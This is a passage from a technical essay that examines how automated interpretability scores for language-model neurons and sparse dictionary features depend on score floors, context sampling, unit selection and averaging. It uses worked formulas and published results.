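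A measure can pass both tests and still be unfair between neurons and features. The tests check only whether a damaged explanation scores lower than a correct one *for the same unit*, and Oikarinen and colleagues present them as necessary but not sufficient. Correlation passes, yet a perfect on-or-off explanation scores 0.89 at one density and 0.53 at another. F1 instead favours units that fire often. The empty explanation "any token" has perfect recall and precision $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.63 for a neuron active on 46% of tokens and 0.002 for a feature active on one in a thousand. Switching from detection to F1 would therefore replace one density effect with another.

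### The floor under SAEBench's score

Many recent comparisons of dictionaries rely on the automated score in SAEBench, a public suite of tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it as similar to detection, but its mix of contexts is different. For each feature the judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the explanation and 14 stretches of text:

- ten drawn at random;
- two that contain the feature's strongest activations;
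- two drawn with probability proportional to activation.

The judge picks the stretches it expects to activate the feature, and the score is simply the share of correct answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using stretches of 21 tokens. A stretch counts as active if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum, and the judge may answer "None".

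A rare feature will almost always be inactive in all ten random stretches. A judge that always answers "None", without reading the explanation, is then right on 10 of 14 stretches, or 0.71. If a unit is active in a fraction $w$ of random stretches, always answering "None" scores $10(1-w)/14$ and always choosing every stretch scores $(4+10w)/14$. These scores are both 0.5 when $w = 0.3$, which corresponds to a token density of about 1.7% if firing is independent. Above that density, a judge that ignores the explanation does better by choosing every stretch. A neuron that fires in every stretch could score a perfect 1 with the explanation "any text". The base rate therefore helps very rare and very common units, but not those in between.

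A judge that ignores the explanation can get 10 of the 14 answers right, so the published scores are less impressive than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran the test five times on each of four widely used SAEs and got averages between 0.82 and 0.87, which is between 11.5 and 12.2 correct answers out of 14.

Karvonen and colleagues report that sparser SAEs and wider SAEs tend to score higher. The floor, which is the score for always answering "None", also predicts both trends. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, raising L0 from 20 to 640 makes the average feature fire on about 1% of tokens instead of 0.03%, and the floor drops from 0.71 to 0.58. At a fixed L0, adding features makes the average feature rarer, which raises the floor. Sparser and wider dictionaries may well contain clearer features too, but these scores can't separate that explanation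 from the effect of the floor.

Weak evidence suggests that part of the trend has little practical value. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of their 90 SAEs with how well the features steer a model, meaning how well adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changes its output. Across all 90, the rank correlation was weak but positive, at 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among SAEs of matched sparsity, it averaged 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. This drop is what we would expect if sparsity were inflating the correlation, although it is within the uncertainty of the two figures, and steering is only one possible use of the features.

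### How reliable the automated score is

Chanin audited six SAEBench tests and found that the automated interpretability score is repeatable but not very good at telling SAEs apart. Rerunning it on the same SAE with different random seeds changed it by about 0.5%, so a gap of 0.016 between two single runs is larger than the noise. But the scores of four deliberately dissimilar SAEs differed by only 1.8 times the variation between successive checkpoints of one training run. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14. Chanin calls picking a winner from one checkpoint at the lower ratio "roughly a coin flip", but still lists the score among those worth reporting by default.

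Published gaps between neurons and features are often much larger than the gaps between SAEs, so the main worry is the validity of the scores rather than noise of this size. For three of the six tests, Chanin could check the scores against artificial activations built from known features. Chanin could not do this for automated interpretability, because artificial features have no natural-language meaning for a judge to describe.

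Chanin ran the score on two deliberately broken versions of an SAE with about 16,000 features. The trained original scored 0.790, and so did a version with a shuffled decoder, in which every feature kept its firing pattern but received another feature's output direction. The scores match because the judge is shown only when a feature fires, so a high score is no evidence that the feature's direction has any meaning in the model. A version with random weights, adjusted to the same L0, scored 0.694.

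That last figure is close to the score from always answering "None". The SAE's L0 was about 125, so its average feature fires on 0.8% of tokens, and for such features always answering "None" should score between 0.61 and 0.71. The trained SAE's lead of 0.10 over an equally sparse random one is evidence that the score reflects learned structure as well as sparsity, but in a test of 14 stretches that lead amounts to only about 1.3 more correct answers.

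### Is on-or-off the right target anyway?

Paulo and colleagues defend tests that ignore activation strength. They think an explanation should work as a binary classifier that separates contexts where a unit is active from those where it is not. They argue that a feature is inactive so often that a predictor could capture most of its variance by outputting the average nonzero activation when the feature should fire and zero otherwise.

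We can check this with the correlation formula, since such a predictor captures a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. For a rare feature, this share is close to $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 80% at $c = 0.5$, 50% at $c = 1$ and about 31% at $c = 1.5$. The argument therefore holds only if the feature's nonzero activations are fairly uniform as well as rare.

Where that condition holds, the defence is a good answer to the complaint that detection and fuzzing ignore activation strength, but only for features. For a neuron active on 90% of tokens, with $c = 0.5$, on-or-off prediction captures 29% of the variance, and for a gated neuron "on" has no natural definition. Testing when a unit fires therefore covers most of what a typical feature does but can miss most of what a dense neuron does. A neuron might have a simple meaning that lies entirely in its activation strength, for example by rising steadily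 with the formality of the text, and this would not improve its detection score.

The defence also does not solve the precision problem. Paulo and colleagues note that active contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones for a feature, and take this as a reason to care more about telling inactive contexts from active ones. But at that rate there are 10,000 inactive contexts for every active one, so an explanation that wrongly covers 5% of them produces 500 false alarms for each correct hit. In their test, which uses 100 contexts of each kind, the same error rate lowers the explanation's accuracy by only 0.025.

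## Which contexts are the units scored on, and whom does the choice favour?

Testing a unit on 100 active and 100 random inactive contexts is one way to sample its behaviour. Some researchers score units on their strongest contexts, others on the whole range of activations, and others on sentences that a language model writes for the test. The choice can change a unit's score by more than the usual gap between neurons and dictionary features, and some options favour the neurons.

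### When it is enough to recognise the fragment

Hoagy Cunningham's July 2023 forum post, which preceded the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, compared dictionary features from the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the stream's own coordinates. As in the later paper, the test mixed five top-activating fragments of 64 tokens with five random ones. On this mixture, the features scored no higher than the coordinates. The coordinates also scored higher than random directions, which surprised Cunningham.

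Cunningham then scored the two kinds of fragment separately. The features beat every alternative on both the top fragments and the random fragments.

The reversal is possible because some directions in the residual stream have high activations throughout a fragment. A few coordinates, for example, were active throughout text that was mostly numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" helps the scorer distinguish such a fragment from a random one, but doesn't help it predict which tokens within the fragment have higher activations.

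We can work out how much credit this earns. Suppose half the tokens come from top fragments and half from random ones, where the unit is silent. Within the top fragments its activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $cm$, this time counting the zeros. The scorer predicts 1 on every token of a top fragment and 0 everywhere else. That is the on-or-off prediction of the previous section with $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so

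$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1/2}{1/2 + c^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+2c^2}}.$$

A unit that is steadily active throughout its top fragments, with $c = 0.5$, scores 0.82. A unit that fires on only 3 of the 64 tokens, with equal strength on each, has $c^2 = 61/3$ and scores only 0.15 with the same kind of explanation.

To score well, the sparse unit needs an explanation that identifies which tokens are active. Suppose its explanation finds two of the three active tokens in each top fragment, wrongly marks two inactive tokens as active, and produces no false positives in the random fragments.

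| Unit and explanation | Top and random together | Top only |
|---|---|---|
| Steady unit, explanation recognises the fragment | 0.82 | 0 |
| Sparse unit, explanation recognises the fragment | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sparse unit, explanation finds most of the tokens | 0.57 | 0.55 |

A constant prediction is scored as 0, as it was for Bricken and colleagues. The steady unit scores higher on the mixture even though its explanation predicts none of the variation within a fragment, which is the pattern Cunningham found. Its score of 0.82 is an upper limit because it assumes the unit is silent in random text, and a dense unit rarely is. If the unit's average activation in random text is a quarter of its top-fragment level, with the same spread, it scores 0.60, still slightly higher than the sparse unit.

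This confound favours dense units, so it usually puts the dictionary at a disadvantage. It is strongest in the residual stream. In an MLP layer of the same model, the post found features outscored neurons even on the mixture. The post also picked top fragments by their *average* activation, which selects stretches where a dense unit's activation stays high. Picking them by peak activation would weaken the effect.

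It is still useful to know that a direction tracks numeric text. But understanding how a model processes text token by token requires knowing how activation varies within a fragment, and Cunningham's features did better on that.

### Random fragments that are not quite random

The post, like the later paper, accepted a random fragment only if the unit's activation varied within it. This rule excludes almost no fragments for a neuron active on 46% of tokens, because its activation varies in practically every one. But if a feature fires on one token in a thousand, independently of other tokens, only 6.2% of 64-token fragments contain any activation. The rule discards the other 94%, and in the remaining fragments the feature fires on 1.6% of tokens, sixteen times its usual rate.

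When only random fragments are scored, this selection raises the feature's score but not the neuron's. For example, an on-or-off explanation that wrongly covers 5% of inactive tokens, with $c = 0.5$ among the nonzero activations, would score 0.12 on ordinary text but 0.43 on the accepted fragments.

In the mixture of top and random fragments, the same rule can lower the feature's score. A random fragment in which a selective unit fires is likely to resemble that unit's top fragments, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. Cunningham offered this as a reason why putting thresholds on neurons and random directions hardly raised their scores.

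### Strong and weak activations

Researchers also decide how much weight to give a unit's weaker activations. Suppose a unit has 10,000 activations that fall off exponentially, the strongest being 9.2 times the mean. Activations above a quarter of that maximum occur only on one topic, and those below it occur on unrelated text. If the explanation names the topic and produces no false positives, the detection score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r+1)$, where $r$ is the share of active contexts that are on topic.

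| How active contexts are drawn | Share on topic | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equally from ten bands of equal width | 74% | 0.87 |
| Equally from ten deciles | 10% | 0.55 |

The last two methods both "sample across the range", but they give very different results because most activations are weak. Equal-width bands, like those Bricken and colleagues used, draw about three quarters of the contexts from the strongest 10% of activations, while decile sampling draws only a tenth from there. The imaginary unit is an extreme example, but its distribution has a realistic shape. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activations of gated neurons peak sharply at zero and have long tails on both sides.

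The choice of contexts also matters before scoring, when researchers select examples for the explainer. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest contexts with ones written from examples drawn by quantile across its whole activation range, and scored both by decile sampling. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations from the strongest contexts and 0.77 for those from the whole range. With explanations from the strongest contexts, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive text but missed more weak activations.

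Explaining a feature from a broader sample of contexts, rather than only its strongest, could raise or lower its score. One feature's strongest contexts led to an explanation about buffers, as in chemistry or computing, which scored 0.74 on detection. A broader sample added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. Another feature's strongest contexts led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the broader sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. A study that both explains and scores units on their strongest contexts would not show that the first explanation left out "buff".

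All of these results concern dictionary features. Testing whether strong-only sampling inflates scores more for neurons than for features requires varying the sampling for both, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did.

The 2026 study used the sort eval, a test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes. The test needs no written explanation of what a unit represents. A judge sees example contexts for two units, then a further context that activates one of them, and has to say which. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, each unit had ten example contexts of up to 40 tokens, and every configuration had 500 trials. The units came from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The team treated the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, keeping only the largest on each token.

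The team chose the ten examples in two ways:

- the ten contexts with the highest peak activation;
- one context from each of ten equal-sized groups, ordered by peak activation.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features with the strongest contexts, but noticeably worse with contexts from across the range. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them. If accuracy were about 85% for both groups, 500 trials each would leave a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.4 points on the difference, so there could still be a small gap with the strongest contexts.

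So sampling only strong activations favours neurons in this comparison, partly because their weaker activations are more mixed. It also favours them because the number of examples is fixed, while neurons fire more often. If 64 of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons stay on per token, the average neuron fires about 31,000 times in the 10 million tokens the team cached. In the sparser of the two public transcoders for that layer, the average live feature fires about 2,700 times. Ten examples are then the top 0.03% of the neuron's activations but the top 0.4% of the feature's, so the neuron's examples are likely to look less mixed.

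A good sort score doesn't prove that a unit has one meaning, either. Suppose a neuron responds equally to four unrelated topics, none of which the other unit shares. The chance that none of ten examples shares the test context's topic is $(3/4)^{10}$, or 5.6%. A judge who recognises every topic match and guesses when there is none would be right 97% of the time. With forty topics, the judge would be right 61% of the time. The score therefore falls substantially only for units that respond to many topics.

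Shabalin and Piotrowski also took 50 random neurons and, for each, collected up to 4,096 of the strongest activations in a million tokens. They grouped these into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active, then asked a judge to tell pairs of clusters apart. The judge was right 93% of the time. One neuron fired on words including "red", "transparent", "display" and "visible". This supports the view that even fairly strong activations cover several themes, but they did not run the same test on dictionary features, and a feature for colours might also split into distinct clusters for red and blue.

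### Inactive contexts: random, similar or invented

The cricket feature from the previous section scored about 0.975 with the explanation "text about sport", because only 5% of random text is about sport. If half the inactive contexts were about other sports, the false-alarm rate would be at least 0.5 and the score at most 0.75. If all of them were about other sports, the score would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

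Paulo and colleagues suggest finding the similar features that would supply such contexts by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is high when two directions point nearly the same way. They cite earlier work in which many explanations did not distinguish a feature from its near neighbours. But choosing contexts by cosine similarity would bias a comparison with neurons against the features. A dictionary with 131,000 directions is more crowded than a layer with 10,000 neurons, so a feature's nearest neighbours will usually be closer to it in meaning, which makes its test harder. Choosing the difficult contexts for both groups by the similarity of the texts would avoid this bias.

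A language model can also write the contexts. In Anthropic's contrastive eval, a model writes two sentences that are as alike as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as democracy or the taste of coffee. The judge then sees examples for a feature that is active on only one of the sentences, and picks the sentence that activates it. The team designed the test after seeing, for instance, a "flower" feature activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The test would be hard to apply to gated neurons, because they are almost never inactive on either sentence.

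Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, scored both neurons and SAE features on sentences written by a model. The model read a unit's description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation was higher, on average, in the first five.

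In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of neuron descriptions written from strongly activating examples passed, as did 90% of descriptions already selected by simulation score. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, even descriptions that combined activating examples with the tokens a feature promotes passed only 67% of the time.

I would not read this as a win for neurons, because the models differ and so does the score for a worthless description. A dense neuron is active in all ten sentences, so one of the two averages is bound to be higher, and a worthless description passes half the time. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will most likely be inactive in all ten. If each sentence has 20 tokens and the feature fires independently of the description, it will activate in about 18% of tests, and the description will pass in half of those, or about 9% of all tests. The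 pass mark therefore favours dense units, much as the mixed fragments did.

### The corpus, the length and the document

The corpus the contexts come from affects what a unit appears to mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues for the finding that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit. That paper predates the work on sparse dictionaries for language models.

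The corpus also determines which dictionary features appear at all. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 features over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus, in 256-token stretches. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Lengthening the stretches to 1,024 tokens, as in training, also reduced the share that never fired, to 5%. Among features that did fire, median detection scores were similar, at 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. Neurons that fire on a large fraction of all tokens would still appear in any corpus of that size.

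The "strongest" contexts also depend on how much text is sampled. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays the contexts that activate units, uses 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, about 122 million tokens in all. For a Qwen3 4B transcoder, it uses 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, or 2.1 million tokens. If a feature fires once in a million tokens, there would be about 122 activations to choose from in the larger sample and two in the smaller.

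A vague explanation is more likely to be wrong about a longer context. Suppose a rare feature responds only to prices in euros, its explanation is "numbers", and one token in 50 is a number. If numbers occur independently, 17% of random nine-token contexts contain one, compared with 73% of 64-token contexts. The detection score falls from 0.92 to 0.64, though the feature and its explanation are the same. In practice the effect may often be smaller. Paulo and colleagues found no significant change when they varied the length of the examples modestly, but they expect 32-token contexts to miss what some features respond to over longer passages.

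Finally, several fragments may come from one document. If all the top fragments come from the same contract, the explainer may write "legal text", and the scorer will recognise the remaining fragments even if the unit responds to something else in that contract. Units that stay active over long passages would gain most from such repeats. Cunningham took only one fragment from each line of the corpus to avoid this, and warned that repeats can produce strong but spurious correlations, especially when scoring mixes top and random fragments.

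### Why scores from different samples cannot be set side by side

| Study | Context length in tokens | Active contexts | Other contexts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham's forum post | 64 | Five with high average activation | Five random, with some variation | Correlation |
| Bricken and colleagues, activation test | 9 | 30 from across the activation range | Ten random, 20 with the top tokens in new settings | Rank correlation |
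| Paulo and colleagues | 32 | 100, by decile sampling | 100 random inactive | Accuracy |
| SAEBench test by Karvonen and colleagues, as Wang and colleagues ran it | 21 | Two strongest, two drawn in proportion to activation | Ten random | Accuracy |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Up to 40 | Ten strongest, or one from each of ten groups | The same for a second unit | Accuracy of a choice between two units |

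Accuracies in this table aren't always directly comparable. The large SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested had a median detection score of 0.74 to 0.76, while the four SAEs that Chanin ran through SAEBench averaged between 0.82 and 0.87. But uninformative answers score 0.50 on the first test and, for very rare features, about 0.71 on the second. If scores are rescaled so that this baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the first SAE gets 0.48 to 0.52 and the other four get 0.38 to 0.55, so the apparent lead disappears. Even the rescaled scores can't be used to rank the dictionaries, because the first test drew half its contexts from across each feature's activation range, while the second guaranteed only four active contexts out of 14, two of them the feature's strongest.

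## Which neurons and which dictionary features enter the comparison?

Researchers have to choose which units to score before they choose contexts. The word "neuron" can refer to several things in a transformer, and a large dictionary contains many features that fire too rarely for the usual tests.

### Where the neurons come from

Researchers have used "neuron" to mean either a hidden activation in an MLP layer or a component of the output that the layer adds to the residual stream.

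The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of the hidden activations separately, so what the layer computes depends on which axes it uses. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives $(1, -1)$. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, because the architecture makes training more likely to align concepts with them.

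The output and the residual stream have no such axes. Apart from some details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, the stream's coordinates may still carry some meaning, since they outscored random directions in Cunningham's forum post.

Even so, beating these coordinates is a weak result, and they are the main baseline Cunningham and colleagues used. Bricken and colleagues scored hidden activations, as did Shabalin and Piotrowski. Templeton and colleagues scored MLP neurons, and Paulo and colleagues do not specify where in the model their neurons are.

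The site also affects the features' scores. For two SAEs with 262,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.83 in the residual stream and 0.79 on MLP outputs. A difference of this size could explain a little of the gap that Templeton and colleagues found between residual-stream features and MLP neurons.

### Small circuits from hidden activations

Arora and colleagues measured how much the site matters for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured in logits, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

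$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference that remains when every unit is fixed at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 logits, the circuit by 3.6 and the fully averaged model by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

Earlier circuit studies had used MLP outputs as their neuron baseline, but equally faithful circuits made of hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller. With the usual method of estimating effects, these circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations while estimating each unit's effect. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour. The results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

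This experiment measures how few units a behaviour needs, not how easily anyone can explain them, and a neuron with a large effect can have a poor explanation. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the team read examples for the neuron with the largest effect at the subject noun and found that it fires negatively on plural subjects in English. The automatic description of its negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which would not lead a scorer to plural subjects. The team also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which the team picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

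### One gated neuron, two units

In the formula for a gated neuron, $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, let the two weighted sums be $g = w_g \cdot x$ and $u = w_u \cdot x$. The usual $\sigma$ is close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative, so a large activation of either sign generally needs a strongly positive $g$. The sign of $a$ then follows the sign of $u$:

- For a large positive activation, $g$ and $u$ must both be strongly positive, so the input should point along $w_g + w_u$.
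- For a large negative activation, $g$ must be strongly positive and $u$ strongly negative, so the input should point along $w_g - w_u$.

The product of these two directions is

$$(w_g + w_u)\cdot(w_g - w_u) = \lVert w_g\rVert^2 - \lVert w_u\rVert^2,$$

so they are perpendicular if the two weight vectors have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that they are roughly perpendicular, and for that reason treat each neuron as two units.

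The two sides can still be related, because both need a positive $g$. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. One neuron activates most positively on texts that include some about the American east coast and the eastern Sierra, and most negatively on texts about the Pacific Northwest. Perhaps $g$ responds to American regions and $u$ separates east from west. In other neurons, the two sides have less in common. For example, one neuron that Arora and colleagues examined fires positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

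To see what happens when researchers ignore the sign, take an invented neuron with an activation of +1 on plural nouns, −1 on Russian pronouns and 0 elsewhere. Each topic covers a fraction $p$ = 1% of tokens. If the explanation names both topics but leaves out the sign, the scorer predicts 1 on both. The two halves cancel, and the correlation with the true activations is 0. If the explanation covers only the positive topic, the correlation is

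$$\rho = \frac{p}{\sqrt{2p}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-p)}} \approx 0.71 .$$

| Explanation | Activations it has to predict | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns and Russian pronouns" | Both signs | 0 |
| "Plural nouns" | Both signs | 0.71 |
| "Plural nouns" | Positive only | 1 |
| "Russian pronouns" | Negative only, with the sign reversed | 1 |

Scoring both signs together therefore puts neurons at a disadvantage. Scoring only the positive side avoids this but ignores half of what the neuron does, and it could favour either neurons or dictionary features. It would help neurons if their negative sides were generally less clean. It would hurt the neuron for plural subjects, because Arora and colleagues found that its positive side was less clean than its negative side.

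Dictionary features rarely face this problem, because most SAEs don't allow negative activations. If both the positive and negative sides of a direction are meaningful, an SAE can give each side its own feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that frequently active features tend to come in such opposite pairs. Each feature in a pair gets its own explanation and score, so a neuron's positive and negative activations should also be explained and scored separately. The neurons in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied don't need to be split, because they pass through a ReLU and are never negative.

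### Did better descriptions help the neurons catch up?

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce split each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by sign, which gave 917,504 units. They collected separate examples for the positive and negative sides of each neuron, then described and scored each side on its own.

They also searched harder for good explanations than earlier studies had. For each unit, a version of GPT-4o mini trained for the task wrote 25 candidate descriptions, a second model trained to simulate activations scored them, and the team kept the best one. Scores for the same unit could vary widely. For example, five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB", while two of the worst referred vaguely to technical terms and official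 documentation. A study that took only one description could easily have recorded this neuron as uninterpretable.

The selected descriptions averaged 0.61 on 100 random neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The average in the original OpenAI work on GPT-2 was 0.15. Much of this rise comes from the simulator. When the team replaced their trained simulator with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model, the same kind of description averaged 0.38. The subject model and the text also differed from those in the OpenAI work, and 20 of the 25 test excerpts for each unit came from its strongest activations.

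Choi and colleagues scored no dictionary features, so their results don't show that the gap between neurons and dictionary features narrowed. Paulo and colleagues report a median simulation score of 0.29 for SAE features with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, which is below the neurons' 0.38. But the two scores can't be compared directly, because Paulo and colleagues test across the whole activation range, which makes their test harder.

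Neurons may have more to gain than SAE features from better explanations, though the evidence is indirect. Paulo and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer raised the median detection score for their SAE features only from 0.74 to 0.75, and human explanations also scored 0.74. To settle the question, researchers would have to give neurons and features the same number of candidate descriptions and score those descriptions on the same kind of contexts.

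The choice of layer also matters. The neurons' average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of the model's 32 layers and then rose, and in some layers the scores formed two separate clusters. Paulo and colleagues found that scores for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B were lower in the first few layers and changed little after that. If both patterns held in one model, a comparison about a third of the way through it would set the neurons' lowest average score against a feature score near its highest.

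### Features too rare to score

The main problem with the dictionary features is that many hardly ever fire. In the SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, or once per 50,000 tokens. Half of those never fired. Few neurons fire anywhere near that rarely.

Paulo and colleagues state a minimum of 200 firings only for their tests of how features affect the model's output. Their full detection and fuzzing tests still require at least 140 contexts in which the feature is active, 40 for its explanation and another 100 for scoring.

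We can estimate how much such omissions could matter. If a share $v$ of the features goes unscored, the average over the whole dictionary is

$$\bar{s} = (1-v)\,\bar{s}_{\text{scored}} + v\,\bar{s}_{\text{unscored}} .$$

Suppose the scored 70% average 0.74 on detection (the published figure is a median, which we use here as a mean), and the other 30% would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The overall average is then $0.7 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.67$. If we leave out the 15% that never fired, since they have no behaviour to explain, it is 0.70.

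So the omission could explain a gap of up to about 0.07 between features and neurons, as long as the missing features do no worse than guessing. It could not explain a large gap, because 58% of the features would have to be missing to bring the average down from 0.74 to 0.60.

Leaving out features that rarely fire can matter more when the gap in scores is small, as it often is between dictionaries. In a smaller SAE for the same model, with about 16,000 features, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times. Its median detection score was 0.70, so it appears less interpretable than the larger SAE. Counting the rare features in both as 0.5 reverses the order, with the smaller SAE averaging 0.68 and the larger one 0.67.

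Bricken and colleagues give some support for guessing 0.5 for features that rare. They found a distinct cluster of features that fired on fewer than one in a million examples, and report anecdotally that almost none were interpretable. They suspected the cluster was an artefact of dictionary training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half of the features fell into a very rare cluster. Nearly all the features in that cluster had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret, and on one input 95% of them fired together.

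But the rare features in the Gemma SAE may be different. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their web corpus with the Pile, the share of features that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. Half of the missing features had therefore been excluded because the web corpus contained too little text that activates them. If those features scored only 0.5, the average over all features that could be scored on the Pile would drop to about 0.70, but the median on the Pile was 0.76. This suggests that 0.67 is a pessimistic estimate, though it isn't conclusive, because changing the corpus can affect the other features' scores too.

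Bricken and colleagues left out dead and very rare features, but these made up 11% of their main dictionary, too few to make much difference. If all of them had scored 50% on the test of output effects, the features' average would have fallen from 74% to 71%, still well above the neurons' 58%.

### Features that recur in another dictionary

Researchers can also select features by whether a second dictionary contains them. For a feature with direction $d_i$, they compute its maximum cosine similarity (MCS) to the directions $d'_j$ of the second dictionary,

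$$\mathrm{MCS}_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert},$$

and keep the features with high values. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a forum post from an early SAE project, describes two groups of features when the second dictionary is larger. One has similarities near 1 and the other near 0.3. The post speculates that the first group contains the real features, and the second dead features or random noise.

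If features that recur across dictionary training runs score higher than the rest, scoring only those features will raise the dictionary's average. For example, if half the features recur and score 0.80 while the rest score 0.60, the selection raises the average from 0.70 to 0.80. Neurons don't go through this selection. An equivalent step would keep only neurons that recur after retraining the language model from a different random start.

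Selecting only features that recur across training runs can also mean comparing neurons largely with near copies of themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes and counted the features that had a close match in a transcoder trained from another random start. In the smallest, with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had such a match, and 7,600 of those (78%) also closely matched a single MLP neuron. The share falls as transcoders get larger, but in the one with a million features, 48% of the 22,000 recurring features still matched a neuron.

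### Averaging over units or over activations

Even when every unit has a score, there are two natural ways to average them. The average over units counts each unit once. The average over activations weights each unit by its density $p_i$:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{units}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{activations}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The first shows what to expect from a unit picked at random from a list, and the second shows what to expect from one of the units active on a random token.

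The two can rank the same dictionary and neurons in opposite orders. For example, an invented dictionary might have 1,000 rare features, each active on 0.1% of tokens and scoring 0.80, and 100 common features, each active on 4% of tokens and scoring 0.55. An average token then activates one rare feature and four common ones. The dictionary might be compared with 500 neurons, each active on 1% of tokens and scoring 0.65, so an average token activates five neurons.

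| | Active per token | Average over units | Average over activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Neurons | 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The dictionary wins by 0.13 if we average over units and loses by 0.05 if we average over activations.

Published comparisons have mostly sampled units at random and reported the mean or median, which counts every unit once. An average over activations instead weights each unit by how often it fires, and firing rates in real dictionaries vary enough for the choice to matter. In an SAE whose average feature fires on one token in 2,600, a feature that fires on half of all tokens has as much weight in an average over activations as 1,300 average features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that transcoder features that closely match a neuron fire, on average, more than ten times as often as the others, so this kind of average gives them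 far more weight.

The average over activations is more relevant to someone using dictionary features to read a particular text. The unscored features also barely affect this average. In the SAE with 131,000 features, the rarest 30% can contribute at most about 7.9 million activations over 10 million tokens. With 50 features active per token, the total is 500 million, so the unscored features account for less than 2% of the weight.

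## Does the advantage survive when neurons are made equally sparse?

If dictionary features score higher on interpretability largely because they fire rarely, neurons should score nearly as high once researchers make them fire about as rarely. One early test of this was small, and two larger tests gave conflicting results. Neurons still scored far below features in one, but almost as high as features in the other.

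### Moving the threshold

In an early test, Cunningham's July 2023 forum post compared the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer in Pythia-70M with a dictionary of 2,048 features trained on that layer. The features scored higher, but each also had a learned bias, almost always negative, followed by a ReLU. If activations are written as $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot x - \theta)$, the features therefore differed from the neurons in both the direction $d$ and the threshold $\theta$.

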